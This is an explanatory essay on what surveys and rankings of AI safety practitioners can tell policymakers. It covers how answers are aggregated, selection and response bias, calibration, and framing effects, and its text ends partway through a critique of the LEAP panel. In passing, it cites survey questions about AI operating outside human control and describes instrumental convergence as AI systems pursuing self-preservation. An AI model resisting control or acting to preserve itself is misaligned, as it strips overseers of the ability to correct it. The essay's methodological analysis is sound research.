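# What rankings drawn from AI safety practitioners can and cannot tell policymakers

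## What is a practitioner ranking, and how does one reach a policymaker?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A practitioner ranking is an ordered list of risks, research areas or policies, built from the answers of people who work in this field. Typically, a small team sends a questionnaire to a few hundred practitioners, averages their answers and sorts the items by average score. This is one kind of expert elicitation, which is any procedure that collects experts' judgments in a form that others can combine or use in a decision.

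Practitioner rankings appeal to policymakers partly because better evidence is scarce. Governments must decide which of many AI risks to deal with first, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have little information about how developers test their systems or how well the available safeguards work. A ranked list from people who work on these problems looks like a reasonable substitute.

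No degree or licence defines an AI safety practitioner, so each survey team decides who counts. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) chose sectors first, then organisations, then individuals, and judged expertise partly by publications and job roles. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and their 92 invitations went mainly to AI companies, universities and civil society. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in late 2022 to 229 people it believed knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work that gives great weight to the far future, and 107 replied. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) mainly invited people who had written technical papers. The February 2026 survey of the Summit on Existential Security,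 which yielded 59 published responses, covered people who attended the summit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, consults a standing group of AI experts with diverse backgrounds, so its lists are practitioner rankings only in a loose sense.

### Turning answers into an order

In a GovAI survey in April and May 2023, 51 people rated how strongly they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab is a company trying to build it. Schuett and colleagues scored the answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree" and left "I don't know" out of the averages. Risk assessments before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities had the highest mean scores, at 1.9. Third-party audits,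 safety restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) followed at 1.8. Notifying other labs had the lowest mean score, at 0.4.

The order of a ranking depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose six of ten respondents strongly agree with measure A and four strongly disagree, while all ten somewhat agree with measure B. A ranks first by the number of people who strongly agree, six to zero. B ranks first by mean score, 1.0 to 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. GovAI's paper reports both kinds of figure, and they put different measures last. Notifying other labs has the lowest mean, but avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

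An agreement scale also lets respondents approve of every practice, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Respondents never had to choose one practice over another, which is most of what setting priorities involves.

Some teams ask experts to rate each item on two scales. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied average importance by average tractability, so an area scoring 4 on both (16) ranks above one scoring 5 and 3 (15), though adding the scores would have tied them. The OECD's experts scored 131 items from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", the power of like-minded governments to make a difference if they had the political will. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), staff then plotted the items in four quadrants. The quadrant for items that scored low on both scales was first labelled "not worth it" and later "not high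 priority".

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness, drawn from the judgments of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance. A shared online hub of security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness but is not in the top ten for importance.

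Rethink Priorities asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. This differs from asking how important each goal is, because someone can think a goal is vital but not want more money for it if others already fund it.

Respondents can also pick favourites, such as a top three, and the analyst counts the picks. In 2024, 76 specialists in areas from AI safety to critical infrastructure rated 27 measures for reducing the risks of general-purpose AI and also picked the combinations they preferred. The same measures led both the ratings and the picks: incident reporting together with the sharing of security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. The two formats can disagree, because an item that everyone places fourth gets no votes in a pick-three question.

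Finally, a team can ask for probabilities and rank the risks by them. Participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. Readers can interpret a figure of 10% without seeing the rest of the list, unlike a mean agreement of 1.8.

### Routes into policy

GovAI designed its survey with policymakers in mind. The paper describes a simple path by which a practice becomes law: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies take them up, and legislators codify the standards. GovAI aimed to help best practices emerge, but the paper suggests that the survey could also inform the later steps. US regulators and legislators could use the findings to "prioritize different policy interventions", and British officials could use them in drafting AI regulations.

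The OECD's meeting notes show that the results of one exercise were actually used in the next. Its experts began scoring the 131 items in August 2023. Staff took the top fifth for importance, kept those in the upper half for actionability, and used them to sketch desirable and undesirable futures. By June 2024 the OECD had a draft report identifying ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy options (OECD, 2024). The published version, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, calls on governments to consider clearer liability rules and AI "red lines", among other priorities.

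In July 2024 the OECD opened a public consultation on thresholds, meaning the levels of risk, capability or computing power beyond which an AI system needs extra safeguards. To show that the topic mattered, it cited its own expert group, which it said "has found" the controlled development and deployment of high-risk systems to be among the most important actions needed.

A new expert survey, in effect the successor to GovAI's, ran alongside the consultation. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people to say how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part. Three of the authors took preliminary results to the OECD's expert group in November 2024. The OECD's published notes of that meeting (2025) describe all 166 participants as members of its own network, although 111 of the invitations had gone to researchers outside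 it. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also mentions the survey. It reports on talks that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held with AI companies and EU officials at the AI Action Summit.

In the United States, the route was a public call for comments. In April 2025, the White House science office asked for views on a national plan for AI research and promised in its notice (Federal Register, 2025) that replies would inform its work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank behind the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, submitted four recommended goals. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI* cites the survey as one reason the institute was "uniquely positioned" to advise. Its executive summary mentions the 105 research areas but omits that 53 people rated them. We don't know how much weight officials gave to any of this, and a promise to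 consider submissions is weak evidence of influence.

Commercial interests can also reach policymakers through a ranking. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security audits to AI developers and governments. In the paper's results, specifications for red teaming rank second for cost-effectiveness, and auditing protocols rank seventh for importance. Gekker and colleagues disclose this overlap, and also that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute where several co-authors work, asked its peer reviewers to look for bias from Irregular's involvement. A policymaker who sees only the top ten won't learn about that involvement or the review.

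### Four readings of the same list

Take the entry for third-party audits in GovAI's list. A reader could take its high place as evidence of four different things:

- what respondents believe: 98% of them agreed that labs should commission such audits;
- what is true: advanced AI models have dangerous flaws that outside auditors would find and developers would miss;
- which measures work: harm would fall if labs commissioned audits;
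- what ought to be done: a government should require audits ahead of other uses of the same money and political effort.

The survey is direct evidence only of what respondents believe. The 98% is a share of respondents, not the probability that audits work, which no respondent stated. Respondents could all agree and still be wrong about the flaws or the auditors. Audits could also reduce harm but have drawbacks that outweigh that benefit. And since the statements were about what labs should do, a respondent may have strongly agreed because audits make companies answerable to someone, without having a firm view on how much harm audits prevent.

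Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the authors' direction. Two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because their aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk differ. If that holds for an explicit forecast, it holds more strongly for a rank, which usually already combines a forecast with some values.

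For its importance scale, for example, the OECD asked experts how important it was "that governments focus on this item", and told them to combine the size of the possible impacts and their probability in one score. A low score could mean that an expert thought a risk was unlikely, or that it was likely but not very harmful. The experts asked the OECD to make clear that a low score on the other scale, actionability, meant an item was hard to act on, not that it deserved low priority. Some also suspected that people had given higher scores to topics they already knew, including AI safety.

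The consultation notice also used the phrase "has found", which turned the group's belief into a recommendation. Its members had rated controlled development highly, but they had not shown that it works, as a trial can show that a drug works.

Schuett and colleagues were more careful in their thresholds survey. They warn that they never asked whether thresholds were appropriate, so their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Respondents agreed most strongly (a mean of 1.56) that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors, but a person who opposes thresholds altogether could agree with that. Even experts who want thresholds have to decide how safe is safe enough, and according to the OECD, participants in the summit talks acknowledged that such choices are "laden with value judgements".

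### Calibration, and why a rank has no score

One can check whether experts are right about the world if they give probabilities for events that later either happen or do not. Calibration is the match between those probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster announces a 90% chance on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but is more informative because the forecasts separate days when rain is likely from days when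 it is unlikely.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both qualities. For each question, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and square the result; then average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so confident errors are penalized heavily. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In the rainy town, the constant forecaster scores 0.21 and the discriminating one 0.09. Since neither has any calibration error, the whole gap comes from distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. The score also gives people a reason to be honest, because someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they say 90%.

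A rank alone can't be scored, because it is not a probability and no event would show that third place was correct. Someone first has to tie the ranking to an observable outcome. For example, "Cyberattacks rank above fraud" becomes testable if it means that a named database will record more AI-assisted cyberattacks than AI-assisted frauds in 2027. With enough such comparisons, one could measure accuracy by counting how many pairs the list put in the right order. Measuring calibration would also require each expert to attach a probability to each comparison, because the list doesn't include their confidence.

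Lists of policies are harder to test than lists of risks. Testing them means estimating the difference each policy makes, and because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a policy, that requires a fair comparison, such as a trial. Outcomes can inform decisions about what ought to be done, but they cannot settle how much one harm should count against another.

After its experts had ranked the possible futures, the OECD set up a separate exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to get probabilities for them that could be checked. It planned to compare the experts' figures with those of superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting, whatever their field. Such checks take time because the outcomes must first be known. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed a lack of resolved forecasts, which any test of calibration requires, among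 the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

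## Who ends up answering, and how far does that shift the result?

A practitioner ranking shows what its respondents believe, but policymakers usually want to know what a larger group believes, such as everyone who works on AI safety. The survey's answers can differ from the larger group's views because of whom the surveyors invited, who replied and who rated each item. This difference is called a selection effect.

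Who answers a survey can shift the scores in a ranking without changing the order. If worried people reply more often, and they score every risk half a point higher than others do, every average rises equally and the order stays the same. The order changes only when the mix of respondents favours some risks over others, as it would if people who worry about losing control of AI systems replied more often than people who worry about biased hiring software.

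### From choosing a career to rating an item

Selection begins when people choose their careers. Someone who thinks advanced AI poses little danger has little reason to work on reducing it, so practitioners are probably more worried than equally knowledgeable people in other jobs. They probably also give extra weight to the dangers that drew them into the field. For narrower questions, such as whether audits matter more than incident reporting, the direction of any bias is unknown, because few people join a profession over a question like that. Departures could shift the results either way, since some people may leave because they come to think the risks are exaggerated, and others because they lose hope of reducing them.

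The surveyors then decide whom to invite, and hand-picked lists tend to draw on their own contacts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the work. Lists like this one, or the summit survey's list of attendees, push results towards the views common in the network they come from.

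The research group AI Impacts reduced this problem by inviting people in bulk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited every author whose address they could find from six leading AI conferences and journals. This leaves little room for the organisers' preferences, but it brings in many people who don't know AI safety. Field mostly invited authors from one of the same conferences, and 63% of the respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

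People interested in the subject are probably more likely to reply to an invitation, which pushes results towards concern if the invitation mentions risk. Workload and employer also affect who replies, but their effect on the answers is harder to guess.

Some surveys also let people nominate colleagues or themselves. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) recruited through professional networks and then followed up participants' suggestions. People tend to suggest others they know and respect, which probably shifts the sample towards the views of the first recruits. When a survey link circulates freely, people with strong opinions are probably the most likely to volunteer, and the response rate is harder to interpret. Field calls the survey's 10% rate an estimate because a precise rate can be calculated only for people who heard about the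 survey by email.

Finally, respondents often choose which items to rate. The GovAI survey left out "I don't know" answers, so each score came only from people who felt able to judge that item. Suppose ten people who work on a method rate it 4.5 out of 5, and forty others skip it but would have given it 3.5. Its published score would be higher than that of a rival method that all fifty rated 4.0. If everyone had rated both, the rival would have scored higher, by 4.0 to 3.7. Specialists won't always favour their own area, since they also know its failures best, but some of the OECD's experts suspected a bias of this kind.

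Skipped questions can also change a headline finding. In the foreword to the national security survey, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions behind that claim. About 34 put the risk at or above their acceptable level, which is 61% of those 56 but 31% of the whole sample. Many of those who didn't give concrete answers to both questions said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level.

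Grace and colleagues largely avoided this problem by showing most questions to random subsets of their sample. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

### What an 11% response rate can hide

Suppose a team invites 1,000 people to say whether they favour a measure, and 300 of them (30%) favour it. Supporters reply at a rate of 20% and everyone else at 7%. The team receives 60 replies from supporters and 49 from others, for a total of 109 and a response rate of about 11%. Support among respondents is 60/109, or 55%. The survey shows a majority in favour when most of the people invited are not, even though everyone who replied answered honestly.

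The usual margin of error doesn't account for this. For 109 replies it is about nine percentage points either way, so the team would report support of between 46% and 64%. That calculation assumes the respondents are a random draw from the people invited, which they aren't. Inviting 100,000 people would shrink the margin to less than one point, but the estimate would still be 55%. Shanahan and Reiner write that they chose their sample size "to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction", but a larger sample reduces only random error.

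The amount of distortion depends on the ratio between the two reply rates. It is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters:

odds among respondents = odds among people invited × (supporters' reply rate ÷ others' reply rate)

In the example, 0.43 × 2.86 = 1.22, and odds of 1.22 correspond to 55%. If 60% of supporters and 21% of others had replied, the overall response rate would have been a respectable 33%, but the survey would still have shown 55% support.

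The team can't make this correction because it doesn't know what the 891 people who didn't reply think. Without any assumption about them, it can only calculate the lowest and highest possible support. If none of them favour the measure, support among all 1,000 is 60/1,000, or 6%. If all of them do, it is 951/1,000, or about 95%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of invited people who didn't reply, here about 89%, so inviting more people wouldn't narrow it unless a larger share replied.

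Bounds are more informative when many people reply and nearly all of them agree. If all 51 of GovAI's respondents rated third-party audits, about 50 of the 92 people invited supported them, or 54%. So a majority of those invited favoured audits even if every non-respondent opposed them. This result does not cover people GovAI did not invite.

Most surveys fall well short of that, and readers need something between trusting the headline figure and accepting bounds of 6% to 95%. One option is to ask how much more likely to reply supporters would have to be than others to overturn the result. If a survey finds 55% support, true support could be 50% if supporters were 1.2 times as likely to reply as others. For a survey that finds 90% support, they would have to be nine times as likely. It therefore takes much more selection to overturn a lopsided result than a close one.

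### Similar questions, different populations

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent surveys, run from University College London. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, chosen at random from a longer list, and offered no payment. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

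The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, while existential risk, such as human extinction, accounted for 3.4%. Related worries had their own categories, including "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these two to existential risk would bring its total to at most 8.4%.

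Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, from the Institute for Security and Technology (a US think tank) and the Forecasting Research Institute, sent 350 invitations in 2026, offered $150 for a completed survey and received 111 responses. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government and 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The researchers warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, but the researchers say they alone are responsible for the analysis. The institute hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

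| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | about 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues | 15% | Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
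| Field | 111 AI experts, mostly academics | about 10% | Agreement that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security professionals | 32% | Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The same group | 32% | Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% said 10% or higher |

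Most of these results can't be compared with one another. The 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues report shows that few researchers put extinction first. They present it as a corrective to the focus on existential risk in AI safety, but it is compatible with the median of 5% that Grace and colleagues found. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening.

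The 77% in Field's survey who agreed that researchers should be concerned about a catastrophe did not necessarily think one was likely. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated".

The other surveys have no figure comparable to the 33% median for loss of control. The same respondents gave much lower probabilities for a catastrophe, possibly because an AI system could operate outside human control without killing anyone.

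The closest match between the surveys is on extinction. A majority of the national security professionals put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. The AI authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years. One might expect the reverse from the security survey's recruitment and sponsor. But we can't tell from these figures which group is more worried, because the questions covered different periods and outcomes, and the AI authors gave a number where the security professionals chose a range.

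O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers a question about the balance of AI's risks and benefits that Britain's Office for National Statistics had already put to the public. Only 9% of researchers said the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. The comparison is rough because the public survey took place in 2023 and covered only one country, but the team found no substantial differences between its UK-based respondents and the rest.

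Respondents to Field's survey rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, so their average comes from about ten people, but the gap is very large for a five-point scale. A survey team could get agreement or disagreement with the statement just by choosing which of these groups to invite.

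### Do specialists worry more because they know more?

Safety researchers may be more worried because they understand the subject better, because worried people became safety researchers, or both. If their understanding explains the worry, policymakers should give their views extra weight. But if worry led them into the field, it is partly why they are in the sample, and counting it as expert evidence would be a mistake.

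Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Survey participants reported how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

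Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation given for instrumental convergence is only −0.23. Squared, that means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The questions also measured whether people knew AI safety vocabulary, which people who started reading because they were worried would also learn. A test with right and wrong answers would have been better evidence of knowledge. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than others with the general machine-learning concepts in the survey.

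Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. AI researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a topic presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it a lot because they are already concerned. They do not choose between the two explanations.

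O'Donovan and colleagues found that concern also varies with other beliefs. About 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. The two groups may know the same amount about today's systems but have different expectations about where the technology will go.

An experiment can separate the explanations better than a correlation can, because researchers choose at random who learns more. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

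This result is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of reading for under five minutes is also weak evidence about the effect of years of study. A stronger test would randomly offer interested researchers a long course, or follow the same people from before they entered the field until well afterwards. Until someone runs such a study, specialists' higher concern is weak evidence that the danger is greater than other researchers think.

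The problem is smaller for questions within the field. Worry about AI may lead someone to become a safety researcher, but it doesn't obviously explain why they prefer one method of monitoring AI systems to another. Their knowledge is a better reason to listen to them on such questions, although they may still favour the methods they work on.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

A survey team can look up who its non-respondents are, even though it can't learn their opinions. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied to the AI authors survey and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that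 most groups responded at similar rates, which understates those gaps.

Uneven response rates distort a result only if the groups also hold different opinions. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia, so the shortage of industry researchers probably made little difference. Respondents who had graduated in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe, so higher participation from Asia would probably have raised the estimate.

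None of this shows whether people with the same job and background replied at different rates because of their opinions. A commenter on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to doubt that selection bias shifted the result much. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction first came up on the third page. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper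 limit on their share. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median estimate of the risk was still 5%.

The last point is the most persuasive because it shows that people with a special interest in AI risk didn't produce the 5% median. Dismissive researchers may still have replied less often than others, since a person can dismiss an idea without having thought about it much. The vague invitation makes that less likely, although it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers.

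In the AI authors survey, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as others, their true share under the odds formula would be 50%. A gap of that size is plausible, since the average invitee was about 1.6 times as likely to reply as someone in industry. So it is uncertain whether most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of such an outcome. It is much safer to say that a substantial minority do, because even if they were three times as likely to reply as others, their true share would still be 31%.

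The University College London survey is harder to assess because O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison with non-respondents. They say some self-selection is likely, but their finding that few researchers name extinction as their main worry would hold even if self-selection were considerable. If researchers with that worry had been only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 10%.

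Surveyors can also try to raise the response rate. Before the main AI authors survey, AI Impacts offered $50 to each person in one trial group and nothing to those in another. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered payment to everyone. Money may be especially useful because it attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject.

### What reweighting can repair

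After a survey closes, the analyst can give more weight to answers from groups that replied less often. Suppose a team invites 500 academics, of whom 40% favour a measure, and 500 people in industry, of whom 20% do, so true support is 30%. If academics reply at a rate of 20% and people in industry at 5%, regardless of their opinions, the team gets 100 academic replies and 25 from industry, and support among respondents is 36%. The team knows that each group made up half of the invitation list, so it gives each half the weight and recovers the true figure: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%.

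Now suppose that opinion affects who replies, as in the earlier example. In both sectors, 20% of supporters and 7% of others reply. Support among respondents is then 66% in academia, 42% in industry and 55% overall. Giving each sector half the weight lowers the estimate only to 54%, while the true figure is still 30%. The estimate stays too high because weighting by sector assumes that respondents within each sector resemble nonrespondents, when in this example supporters are more likely to reply.

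Field split the results by profession and suggests that this may reduce selection bias. The split stops a surplus of safety researchers from raising the overall average, but it doesn't correct for bias within a profession. Sceptical academics may still have ignored the survey more often than worried ones.

Weights can also make an estimate less stable. If a survey has only seven respondents from a group that should make up a third of the total, each of them has a large influence on the result. Weighting also can't supply the views of a group if nobody from it replied.

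Weighting a sample to match a population requires knowing what that population looks like. AI Impacts had a list of authors, and national polls can use a census, but no register of AI safety practitioners exists. An analyst could weight a ranking's respondents to match its invitation list, but that list already reflects the surveyors' choices. Weighting also can't add the views of capable people who looked at the field, thought the risk was small and took a different job.

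## How much do wording and answer format change what people say?

Even when the right people reply, their answers depend partly on the question's wording and answer format. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the substance of the question stays the same.

Surveyors can measure a framing effect by giving each version of a question to a randomly chosen part of their sample. The groups differ only by chance, so if their answers are far apart, the difference between the versions is probably the cause. Grace and colleagues built several such experiments into their October 2023 survey of AI authors. The survey's forecasts are now old, but its experiments are still good evidence of how AI researchers react to wording.

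### Tasks, occupations and dates

Some of the AI authors estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be about the same or earlier. But the group asked about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the group asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2116, 69 years later.

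These dates come from an average of fitted curves, not from the medians of people's answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's pairs, averaged all the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

Because the assignment was random, the gap almost certainly comes from the questions, but the two versions differed in more than one word. Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the occupation version, people first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines,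 although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years, so this one is unlikely to be due to chance.

Grace and colleagues also varied the answer format. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability for each. For the task milestone, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The team does not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a later survey of AI researchers and the public, also split its respondents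 between the two formats.

A policymaker could be fairly confident that AI researchers' forecasts had moved earlier, without having much confidence in the 2047 date. Asking about fixed periods usually produces the later forecasts, yet even that format gave a forecast of 34 years in 2023, compared with a combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

Wording had a smaller effect on the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% among people asked about future AI advances in general, but 10% among people asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a modest shift in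 opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, the 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

A third group answered the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added, and its median was also 5%. Perhaps most respondents thought nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the time limit.

### Percentages and odds for very small risks

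Answer format can matter far more when people estimate rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in "1 in X". They were first shown ten events with known or estimated odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

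| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, beside the examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, and either change could have had a large effect. A box for a percentage encourages people to enter whole numbers from 1 to 99, while a list that includes odds of 1 in 10 million makes such odds seem ordinary. Researchers would need four groups to separate the two effects: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

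The format of a number also changes how people react to it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review, people generally perceive "1 in 20 people" as a greater risk than "5%". If so, someone who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" may need to give a much smaller probability as odds than as a percentage.

Nobody knows which medians are closer to the truth. The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. Simply asking about extinction could therefore inflate the answers.

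Researchers can test formats on rare events whose frequency they know. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who co-wrote the tournament report, asked the host for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. The host guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate higher and more accurate. Karger cautioned that examples might not help on average, and that researchers who know how to ask about lightning may still not know how to ask about extinction, which has no past frequency.

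The odds experiment involved the public, and experts may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect is possible among AI researchers, but doubt that more examples would lower estimates radically, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Those researchers could also have thought more about the risk because they were already worried. Even a much smaller effect would matter. AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, which would become 1 in 25,000 if the odds format lowered it by a factor of 750 rather than 750,000.

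### A vote share reported as a probability

Survey teams can also misdescribe their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The question began, "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose", and then named the three scenarios, so panelists had to predict how many of their colleagues would pick each one as the best match for what had happened.

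The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Both *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, and the full report presented this as "a 23% chance."

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the panelists had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning.

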